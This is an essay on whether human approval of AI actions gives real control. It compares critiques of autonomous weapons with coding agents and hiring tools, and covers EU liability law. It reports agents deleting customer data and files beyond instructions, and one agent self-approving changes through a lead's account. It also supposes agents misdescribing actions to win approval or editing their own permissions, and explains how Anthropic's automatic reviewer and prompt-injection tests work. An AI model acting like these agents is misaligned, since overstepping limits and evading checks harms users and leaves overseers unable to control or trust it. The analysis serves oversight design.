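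In April 2026, an AI agent destroyed three months of PocketOS customer data in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the company's founder, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the AI model Claude Opus, among others. *C'est entièrement la faute de ce type* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"; Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that many people online blamed Crane.

InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) ("I broke something") describes a similar case from that September, involving a developer who used Claude Code. He had told the agent to work on copies and leave his original files alone. It completed ten tasks successfully. During the eleventh, it had to clear a test environment containing 614 folders that were pointers to his working files. The agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. His post on Reddit drew more than 1,400 replies, and a bot that summarises discussions there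 said the commenters agreed unanimously that he had neglected basic development practices.

The critics are right that a separate backup would have saved his files, and only he could have made one. But he had given the agent a clear instruction, and Anthropic was in a better position to make the agent check for pointers before deleting folders. Either could have prevented the loss, so it makes little sense to blame only one. The forum comments are evidence of what programmers think, not of who would be liable in court.

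### Amazon and "user error"

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages (GeekWire summarises the report and Amazon's rebuttal). According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers let the company's agent Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

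Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and called the claim of a second outage in its cloud business entirely false. Gizmodo objected that, although a person could have made the same mistake, an AI agent made it in this case.

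Amazon may be right that this was user error. If somebody gave Kiro permission to delete a live system, that was a mistake, and narrower permissions would have prevented the outage. But the outage could involve both user error and AI error, because the permissions determined what Kiro could do and Kiro chose to delete the environment. The user also worked for Amazon, which makes and sells Kiro, so blaming the user protected the product. This resembles Elish's account, although Amazon didn't publicly name or punish an engineer.

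A similar dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where it was to be discussed. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the tool's role. But it didn't blame only the engineer, since it acknowledged that its systems had let the engineering team's error have a broader impact than it should have.

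Amazon confirmed one new approval rule after the December outage, mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The rules that followed the March incidents are less clear. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before deployment. Other reports claimed that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied this, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV's account is compatible with these denials if the two-review rule covers every change to the critical systems, whether or not anyone used AI.

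A required second reviewer may catch a bad permission, or she may only be another person in the log to blame. Which happens depends on what she can see and how much time she has.

### Who answers in EU law

EU law places most of the liability on companies. The AI Act gives oversight duties to providers and deployers, who can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching them. The ceiling is lower for small companies. The oversight duties don't apply to the ranking tool until December 2027, and the Act gives rejected applicants no claim to damages.

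| Who | Ranking tool | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Fines as provider under the AI Act | Claims under its contract with the shop; product liability for some private losses |
| Employer or shop | Applicants' claims under discrimination and data protection law; fines as deployer | Customers' claims under contract and data protection law |
| Employee who approves | Discipline at work; damages depend on national law | The same |
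| Private user who approves | Does not arise | Her own loss, unless the maker is liable |

The woman who ran the hospital kitchen would therefore make her claim against the employer. If the tool's narrow idea of supervisory experience puts women at a particular disadvantage, this may be indirect discrimination, which does not require intent. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, and the manager's signature is no defence. Data protection law can also apply to the scoring that takes place before the manager signs. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it.

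National law determines how much an employer can recover from an employee. German labour courts, for example, generally don't make an employee pay for slight negligence. She can still lose a promotion or her job, and none of the EU rules on AI prevents that.

The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after that date. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. So the shop can't use it to recover the cost of its wiped database and has to rely on its contract with the agent's maker. The rejected applicant can't use it either, because discrimination and purely financial loss don't trigger liability on their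 own.

The directive matters more when the agent is used at home. Suppose the developer clicks "allow" on the family computer and a defective agent deletes her photographs and her husband's. A court may reduce her compensation if her carelessness contributed to the loss, but it cannot reduce her husband's merely because she clicked, since a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. An approval prompt can therefore weaken the claim of the person who answered it, but not normally the claims of other people. If a claim is plausible, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

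The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims that depend on fault, and gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. For a high-risk system, that fault could have been a deployer's failure to monitor the system as instructed. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants now have to prove causation under national rules, unless another law, such as discrimination law, makes that easier.

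### The case for a named approver

One good reason for organisations to name an approver is that people may take more care if they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with students in a flight simulator. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from relying too much on an automated aid.

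The effect depends on what people expect to account for. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know about it in advance, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect questions about how they decided. A manager who knows that the personnel department only asks why a list is late will probably sign it sooner. Accountability also can't supply missing information. A developer who fears blame may look at "shop_test" for longer, but she won't learn from the name that it leads to the live shop.

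A named approver also gives victims someone to ask, which is useful if that person can find out what happened and correct it. The hiring manager could only tell the rejected applicant, "I never opened your file." The personnel administrator could look up the category and change it, so giving the applicant his name would be more useful.

Supporters of named approvers can also cite command responsibility, under which military commanders answer for what their forces do, but many approvers don't meet its conditions. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible for subordinates' crimes if she had effective control over them, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial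 judges had not properly considered how hard it was for him to act against troops in another country.

Boardman and McNeish note that commanders can also decide where, when and how to use an AI system, and set limits and abort criteria in advance. The civilian equivalent of a commander is usually the person who decides which databases the agent can reach or how many applications a manager must process in an afternoon. Command responsibility therefore supports naming that person at least as much as naming whoever clicks "allow".

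### Questions for a contract or policy

An auditor can put these questions to whoever drafts the contract with the software's maker or the employer's own policy:

- For each serious kind of harm, who could have prevented it, and do they bear a share of the loss in proportion to that power?
- Does a click count as accepting every consequence, including those that the screen didn't show?
- Who has to tell the approver when a setting, permission or model version changes, and who answers if nobody does?
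- Who investigates a failure, and could that person's own decisions be among the causes?
- Can the person who suffered the harm obtain the records?

The last question is of little use if the log contains only a name, a time and the word "allow". The log should also record the exact command, what the screen displayed, how long the prompt was open and how many other prompts the approver had answered that hour. For actions that ran without a prompt, it should record which rule allowed them, who wrote that rule and when. Keeping such a log also means monitoring the employee closely, so the policy should limit who can read it and forbid using it to rank people by speed.

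If the Python script wiped the shop's database, a fuller log would show that no prompt appeared that afternoon, that the developer had allowed all Python scripts last spring, and that a colleague had connected "shop_test" to the live shop a week before the loss. It would also show who had given the agent permission to delete live data.

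## Where the comparison with weapons fails

The most obvious difference between approving a command and approving a strike is that deaths from a mistaken strike are irreversible, whereas the developer can restore the wiped database in an evening if the shop has a recent backup. There are other differences, and not all of them favour the civilian case. The coding agent and the ranking tool also differ from each other, so a lesson from weapons can apply to one but not the other.

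### Actions that can be undone

Critics of autonomous weapons assume that the approver has one chance to be right. In 2014 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against such weapons, listed five levels of human control. Suchman reproduces them in her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025):

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
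3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

In Sharkey's analysis, only level 1 and possibly level 2 meet the minimum conditions for meaningful control. An approval gate is level 3, so it does not meet them, however carefully the approver reads.

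This standard is far too strict for most of what a coding agent does. An agent that renames forty files in a copy of the shop's code needs no approval, because the developer can restore the old names with one command. Undoing also has an advantage over approving beforehand, because she judges a result she can see instead of one she has to predict.

Whether a person can undo an agent's action depends on the circumstances and the time elapsed, as well as the command. Deleting a table is reversible if a recent backup exists and somebody has checked that it restores. Emailing the customer list to the wrong address is irreversible. Other errors become harder to undo as time passes. A wrong price is easy to correct after a minute, but after an hour the shop may have sixty orders at that price.

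Somebody also has to notice the error while it can still be undone. If the shop keeps backups for 14 days and checks its payment records once a month, an error can be a month old when someone finds it, and every backup from before the error may be gone. An auditor should therefore compare how long an error remains reversible with how long people usually take to find it. If finding it takes longer, the approver should treat the action as irreversible.

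By this test, the ranking tool resembles a weapon more than one might expect. The employer could withdraw a rejection the next morning, but only if someone discovered the mistake, and nobody opens the files of rejected applicants. Once another person has the job, the employer may have nothing left to offer. Losing a job opportunity is far less serious than being killed, so the two are alike only in how rarely anyone corrects the error.

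### What a rejected applicant can demand

A person on a target list gets no notice and can't object. Barakat, who survived the 2019 attack in Syria, could take his claim only to the military that had maimed him, and it rejected the claim. Critics can therefore reasonably treat the approver as a target's last protection. The applicant who ran the hospital kitchen has other protections, because she can ask for an explanation, complain to an authority and sue.

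Her right to an explanation comes from Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

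It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the right's starting date, and the July amendments did not postpone Article 86 itself. But under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. An employer can argue that no ranking tool is legally high-risk before then, and the applicant can answer that Annex III already exists and lists hiring tools. The employer seems to have the slightly better argument, because the right depends on the classification. Even after that date, Article 86 may not apply to an older tool, because of the exemption for systems already on the market.

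An employer could also use the manager's signature to argue that the right does not apply. Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* page reproduces, says the right covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, and the employer could claim that the decision was mainly the manager's. A recital only helps to interpret the Act, but it could still support that argument.

How data protection law applies also depends on what the manager did. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), when the GDPR permits a solely automated decision about someone, that person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. These rights don't apply when a person has genuinely reviewed the case, so the applicant has more rights if the manager signed without reading. However, the employer holds the records that would prove the manager didn't read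 the case.

Even if she does get an explanation, the employer might truthfully tell her only that the tool ranked her 140th and the manager approved the list. This describes the tool's role but omits the category that excluded her. That category is arguably among the "main elements of the decision", but the employer may have to ask the vendor about it, and Article 86 gives her a right only against the employer. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the law needs a broad interpretation of "explanation".

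Rejected applicants surveyed for *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) wanted personal feedback on what they should have done differently. There is nothing she should have done differently, because her experience was relevant and the tool ignored it. She needs a correction, which Article 86 doesn't guarantee.

Companies have a poor record with older rights to information. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes requests to seven insurers that together covered at least 90% of the Swedish home insurance market. Three gave no information about the basic workings of the insurance, and another three delayed their answers without a legitimate reason.

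An applicant can complain only if she knows that a tool ranked her. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said that applicants often do not know that employers use AI to screen them.

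Lawsuits are slow. *Mobley v. Workday* began in 2023 against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. That November, Workday asked the judge to stop more than 15,000 people from suing together over age discrimination, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday said that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject and that it "made none of the decisions". It also said that no evidence shows its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that the plaintiffs described the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will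 hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

These are one side's arguments, and some may be right, but they show how a human approver can make it harder to sue a vendor. If managers really decide, the vendor looks less responsible, and a court may have to examine each rejection separately. Employers might instead blame the AI, but in Connecticut they have not been able to use it as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

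The approver is therefore not an applicant's only protection, but the other protections are weaker in practice than they appear. Those protections work best when the employer's records show whether the tool scored each applicant. A duty to explain rejections also gives the manager a reason to find out why the tool ranked an applicant low.

### Testing, logs and secrecy

Simulated tests can show that a weapon's software follows its specification, but Suchman told the UN talks in 2016 that they can never ensure reliability in actual use. Ensuring reliability requires repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of the system in use, and she considered both impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. She gave this as one reason the US abandoned the Strategic Defense Initiative.

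This argument hardly applies to a coding agent. The developer can run the agent on the double charges fifty times overnight, each time on a fresh copy of the shop, and count how many runs damage the payment records. Testing the ranking tool is harder. An auditor can give it thousands of invented applications and see how it treats hospital kitchens, but the employer would have to hire some of the real people it rejected to find out how well they would have done the job.

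Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn about weapons. DiNapoli cites Ashley Deeks's book *The Double Black Box* on the problems of combining government secrecy with opaque AI. Civilian software is usually easier to inspect, if somebody has access and does the work.

Much can go wrong even when a law requires publication, as New York's experience shows. Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain hiring tools to publish "bias audits", with statistics on how applicants of different sexes and races fare. Metaxa (2025) and co-authors collected all 116 public audits that they knew of from the law's first 16 months, and reported extensive difficulty finding them and extracting information. The city's compliance checks were also unreliable. The city examined 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144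 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide. The city also relies on its own agencies to report the AI they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

Even a perfect set of these bias audits wouldn't show whether managers catch a tool's mistakes, because their statistics describe groups of applicants. An employer has to test that separately, and has less excuse than an army for not knowing the answer, since it can run the test without hurting anyone.

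### Whose loss it is

The weapons critique concerns operators who decide what happens to somebody else. With a coding agent, the person who clicks "allow" often has the most to lose. A freelance developer who uses an agent on her own half-finished game may lose only her own work. If she thinks a faster agent is worth occasionally losing an afternoon's work, it is hard to see why a law should make her approve each command.

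She may not pay attention even when it is in her interest, and she can't accept a risk she doesn't know about. If a folder in her game project points to the family photographs, allowing the agent to clear that folder doesn't mean she has agreed to lose them. The photographs may also matter to other people. In the shop, the customers whose records the agent can delete haven't agreed to the risk, so the developer's willingness to take it isn't enough to justify it.

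Job applicants, like the targets of weapons, are third parties. Hale (2026) reported in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* that the plaintiff in the Workday case says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. If he is right, careful managers could not have helped him, because his applications never reached them. A manager also has little personal reason to worry about such cases, because she will probably never hear of them.

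For any approval step, the auditor can ask who loses if the approver is wrong and whether those people accepted the risk. If only the approver loses, the product can let her decide how much checking is enough, as long as it shows her what she is risking. If others lose too, somebody else should have a say in that decision.

### Training and the chain of command

Soldiers who approve strikes belong to an institution that prepares them to do so. Suchman's 2016 paper assumes this preparation, since the human autonomy it discusses is military discipline, in which trained people interpret rules and act on them. Soldiers usually also work within written doctrine and limits set by a commander. DiNapoli objects to the "loop" vocabulary partly because it ignores such earlier human involvement and encourages policymakers to simply add a person to the process. He argues that the US Department of Defense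 in effect already applies a standard of meaningful human control, though a disjointed one.

Someone who installs a coding agent at home has none of this support. Nobody has taught her to recognise a dangerous command or practised handling a failure with her, and she has to decide for herself what the agent may access. The hiring manager may have help from a personnel department, but if she fills five vacancies a year, she uses the tool too rarely to learn its weaknesses.

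The lesson from weapons therefore applies more strongly here. Patriot crews were specialists, yet their training left them poorly prepared to question the machine. An occasional user is unlikely to do better unless her decisions are much easier. The agent's maker can help by setting narrow permissions by default, providing a safe copy to work on and telling users plainly what the agent could destroy. These measures would partly fill the role that doctrine and commanders have in an army.

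The military's advantages come with a system of rank that can make refusal harder. A junior soldier who delays a strike may have to justify the delay to an officer, whereas the developer at home can close her laptop. An employer that copies military training should be careful not to copy that pressure too.

### When the agent itself is the danger

Most of the weapons critique is about mistakes, such as a stale record or a profile that fits the wrong man. Suchman also considers adversaries outside the system, since people in combat work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. But people who oversee AI agents also need protection from the agent itself, which may take actions nobody requested, look for a way around a restriction or give a misleading account of its work.

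Developers train agents to complete tasks, and an agent that is refused permission may be unable to finish. If answers to approval prompts become training data, training may favour requests that people tend to approve, whether or not they should. Suppose people allow "tidy old records" more often than "permanently delete payment history" for the same action. Training on their answers could then make the vaguer description more common, even if no one intended to mislead them.

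The agent's description may be wrong in a way that makes approval more likely, so an approver has even more reason to look for facts that don't come from the agent.

The agent also must not be able to change its own limits. If it can edit the file that lists its permissions, the file does little to limit it. The developer should store the permissions under an account the agent can't use, and keep backups it can't delete.

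A seeded test may also overestimate protection against this kind of failure. Most planted commands resemble honest mistakes, so developers who stop 88 of 100 plainly described commands might stop far fewer if the descriptions were misleading. The company should also plant some commands with misleading descriptions and report those results separately.

Suchman came closest to this problem in a 2016 written answer about predictability, where she said that an unpredictable human-machine system needs built-in opportunities for review and deliberation. That is good advice for agents, but it depends on reviewers being able to trust what they are reviewing. The ranking tool largely avoids the problem because it only produces a list. If the employer replaced it with an agent that could also edit records and write to applicants, the employer would face the problem too.

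### Machine reviewers and Suchman's forecast

Suchman argued in 2016 that nobody could encode the judgment that lawful targeting requires. The laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1949 Geneva Convention calls for "common sense", and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Suchman thought autonomous systems could be reliable only where people can specify, engineer and stabilise the environment, as they do for assembly-line robots. She repeated the argument almost unchanged in her 2025 chapter.

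Anthropic's automatic reviewer is evidence against part of this argument. It stopped 89% of planted dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. It worked without a complete list of dangerous commands, applying loose standards such as whether an action is destructive, so a program can apply a rule that leaves room for interpretation. A current language model that read the rejected applicant's whole file would very likely recognise that managing twelve people in a hospital kitchen is supervisory experience.

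The result shows much less about targeting. A command is a short text with a documented meaning, in an environment people built, but whether a man in a truck is a fighter may depend on facts that no sensor or database contains. Suchman also excluded from her critique defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device posing an imminent threat, so she never argued that machines are unreliable at every dangerous decision. The reviewer's task is probably closer to what those weapons do than to identifying a civilian.

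The testers' poor performance supports another part of her argument, that people can use their judgment only if the arrangement lets them. The program outperformed people answering one prompt after another, but the study didn't compare it with a developer who has ten minutes, access to the hosting company's control panel and a good reason to look. That developer might do much better, though a company that wants its agents to work quickly can't allow ten minutes for every command.

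Measuring catch rates can't settle who ought to decide. Someone may believe that a person must make the decision to kill, even if a program would make fewer mistakes. Few people feel that way about deleting a database, and hiring is somewhere in between. Suchman also wanted somebody to be accountable for the judgment, which the company that chooses a program and sets its rules can be, even though the program can't.

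She put the burden of proof on those who want to automate, and asked for more than general claims about progress in AI. This seems right. The tests on dangerous commands largely meet that burden for that task, but not for rejecting applicants or choosing targets.

### Refusing the use altogether

Improving how people approve targets doesn't satisfy critics who oppose the war itself. In her 2025 chapter, Suchman asks which humans should have "meaningful human control" and includes everyone in whose name a state fights. On this view, people need control over the decision to start a war as well as over the weapons. She asks whether meaningful control might also include refusing to deploy a weapon because the war is illegal.

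Her main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked a memo in which the US National Security Agency asked for help monitoring UN delegates' communications. The agency wanted information that could help the US win support for a Security Council resolution. The British authorities arrested and charged Gun, but dropped the case in 2004 after her lawyer threatened to use disclosure to challenge the war's legal basis in court. The invasion had gone ahead despite the leak and enormous worldwide protests. Better information for each pilot would not have given the protesters any control over whether the war happened.

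Suchman still considers arms control essential and the demand for meaningful human control vital, but she worries that the idea of war governed by reason and control helps to sustain militarism. She wants more diplomacy, international institutions that can hold governments to account, and democratic processes in which the public has the governing voice.

The Iraq case shows that democratic control was lacking more clearly than it shows how to achieve such control. Widening "meaningful human control" to cover the decision to go to war also makes the phrase harder to apply. An investigator can check whether somebody had control over an individual attack, but no weapons designer can build in control over whether a country goes to war. A public can also vote freely for an unjust war. It seems clearer to keep the phrase for the attack and to ask separately whether the war should happen.

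The civilian equivalent is a public decision that nobody may use AI for a certain purpose, however good the approval step is. The EU has made several such decisions. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Having a person approve each image would not make such a system lawful. In Poland, the government eventually stopped profiling unemployed people instead of trying to give clerks more time to correct the profiles.

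For the ranking tool, the public question is whether employers should be allowed to score applicants on how long they are likely to stay. A manager can reorder the list but can't settle that question. A legislature could, or an employer and a trade union could settle it for one workplace. The shop's customers might likewise object to an agent reading their payment records at all, and a better prompt for the developer would not address that objection. An auditor should report such objections separately from the test results.

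### Policing and border control

Police and border officers fall in between. Their decisions can deprive people of their freedom and sometimes their lives, but courts can review many of these decisions. The officers also have training, a chain of command and some secrecy in their work. The AI Act covers many of their systems, although it excludes purely military ones.

Statewatch's *Annex I* lists police uses that count as high-risk where other laws permit them, including polygraphs, tools that evaluate evidence, and tools that use more than profiling to assess whether someone will offend. Article 5 of the Act bans predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, but exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. An officer who merely signs the result could make a banned prediction look like a permitted one, so the critics'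 worry about nominal control applies here almost unchanged.

One example from the AI Act Service Desk resembles a targeting profile. Software flags possible victims of human trafficking by combining indicators such as age, missing documents and travelling with an unrelated adult. A girl on her way to a tournament with her football coach fits some of these. If an officer takes her aside and asks a few questions, a false alarm delays her by ten minutes, while a correct alert may lead to a victim's rescue. If officers detain the coach, a false alarm does much more harm. The alert is the same in both cases, so the amount of checking should depend on what the officer will do next.

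People at a border often have less chance of redress than job applicants. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page describes them as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers border AI systems in principle, but EU or national law can restrict it. COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the delay to the high-risk duties also applies to policing and border control.

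For an asylum seeker, timing may matter more than the explanation. If a country sends her back before a court has heard her appeal, and she was right about the danger, winning may come too late. Suspending removal keeps the decision reversible until the appeal is decided. This may protect her more than giving the officer a better screen, although she still needs a lawyer and a court that looks at the facts. Many people also object to predictive policing or automated border checks as such, and suspending removal doesn't answer that objection either.

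### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from the weapons critique | Does it transfer? | What it means for civilian oversight |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval does not prove control | Transfers | Ask what the approver could know and change, and measure what she stops |
| The system's own account is not enough | Transfers, and is stronger for agents | Find outside facts, and keep permissions and backups out of the agent's reach |
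| Approvers need preparation and limits set in advance | Transfers, and is stronger for untrained users | Build narrow permissions and safe defaults into the product |
| A person must select or start each action | Transfers with changes | Reserve this for serious actions that people can't undo in time, especially those that harm others |
| The approver is the affected person's last protection | Transfers with changes | Applicants have other rights, but need notice and good records to use them; some people at borders have little else |
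| A better gate can legitimise a wrong practice | Transfers with changes | Ask separately whether the public accepts the use; this matters more for hiring and policing than for debugging |
| Nobody can test the system realistically | Does not transfer to the coding agent; holds only in part for the ranking tool | Expect test results, and treat their absence as a failing |
| Machines cannot apply rules that need judgment | Does not transfer as a general claim | Require evidence for each task, and decide separately who must answer for the result |

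## Choosing what to do with an approval step that does not work

Suppose the shop runs a seeded test and its developers stop 20 of 100 planted errors, when the pass mark was 80. The shop can repair the approval gate, hand approval to an automatic reviewer, limit what the agent can do, move human judgment to an earlier stage, or stop using the agent for this work. It should usually combine some of these. An employer whose managers approve bad rankings has the same five choices, but how well each one works is rather different in hiring.

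### Repair the gate

The obvious repair is to ask the person for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person decides about the rest. Designers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo that damage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) gives a working example from scientific computing. Its coding agents read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They have to ask before they submit any computing job and before they write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions.

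Asking people for approval less often does not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's trial, people who had a model make some of the decisions for them blocked slightly less overreach than people who made every decision themselves, though they spent about 20 seconds less. The session was short, so the fatigue that fewer prompts should prevent had little time to develop.

The information shown in the prompt may matter more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 proposed actions on one of four screens. Half the actions were unsafe. People with an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe ones. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 33%. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence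 in a sentence, for instance that an attachment came from raw invoice rows the user had said not to send. People with that screen approved 24%. The difference between 33% and 24% could be chance, but the drop from 55% to 24% is less likely to be.

The better screen also raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. At that pace, 120 prompts in an afternoon take more than an hour to review, so the screen suits an approval step with few prompts.

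Another repair is to have people approve a plan instead of each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites the research system ACE and the coding agent Devin as examples. Devin asks for approval of its plan and again when the code is ready to merge. A plan lets the developer object to the purpose of the work, which a single command rarely reveals. But a plan to "rebuild the test database" looks fine to anyone who doesn't know that "shop_test" now leads to the live shop. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands, but that doesn't show how many dangerous steps they catch.

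Mitchell and colleagues have the longest list of repairs. Some deliberately make approving take more effort. The approver might record her own view before she sees the agent's, or answer a question such as what assumption her approval rests on. A hiring manager, for example, could rank ten files herself before she opens the tool's list. Other repairs are up to the employer, such as enforced breaks, rotating people between supervising the work and doing it, regular practice without AI, and assigning the approval step to someone who gains nothing by approving.

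Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't test these repairs on agents. Most of the ideas come from research on other kinds of automation. The support for rotation, for example, includes a 1996 study of people monitoring automated systems. At least two ideas are new: tracking whether approvers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's writing style changes as approvers tire. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people may dislike tools that curb overreliance, and that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance. A company that adopts these repairs is experimenting, so it should run the seeded test before and after.

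Warning people about the dangers looks like the weakest fix. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices did so more often than those who didn't. That knowledge probably isn't the cause, since heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but it doesn't seem to make developers more careful.

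An approval step that has been fixed can become a formality again. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to review each change. Of the 263 changes merged under that rule, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, which would have looked valid in the log. Signs of this failure include approvals at hours when the approver was away and review times that stay the same as changes get more complicated.

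### Replace the approver with an automatic reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode is the most widely documented replacement for an approval step. Anthropic says it allows actions that only read or search, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the developer can undo from the project's version history. Narrow rules that the user has written still apply. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a two-stage classifier. A fast filter, set to err towards blocking, flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage reasons through them. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

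The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It treats anything the user didn't ask for as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way. After repeated blocks, the decision goes back to the person, or the session ends if there is nobody to ask.

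In the original design, the classifier doesn't receive the results of earlier commands, so it couldn't detect from them that "shop_test" leads to the live shop. Anthropic has since given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. It would probably still miss a connection that a colleague changed last week, unless somebody had recorded the change in the settings.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026, and announced on 22 October that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about how much protection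 the reviewer adds.

Even satisfied users keep some decisions for themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three of Anthropic's customers for the company's blog post *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like the agent speaking for him. Anthropic chose these customers, so they aren't typical, but their caution matches the company's advice that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

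Using the reviewer moves the problem of nominal control up a level, I think to a better place. Somebody still has to decide what the reviewer blocks, but that person has time to try the rule on a thousand old commands and correct it, which a developer answering her eightieth prompt does not. Control is still nominal if nobody at the organization has read the rules, knows how often the reviewer misses errors in the organization's own work, or hears when Anthropic changes the reviewer.

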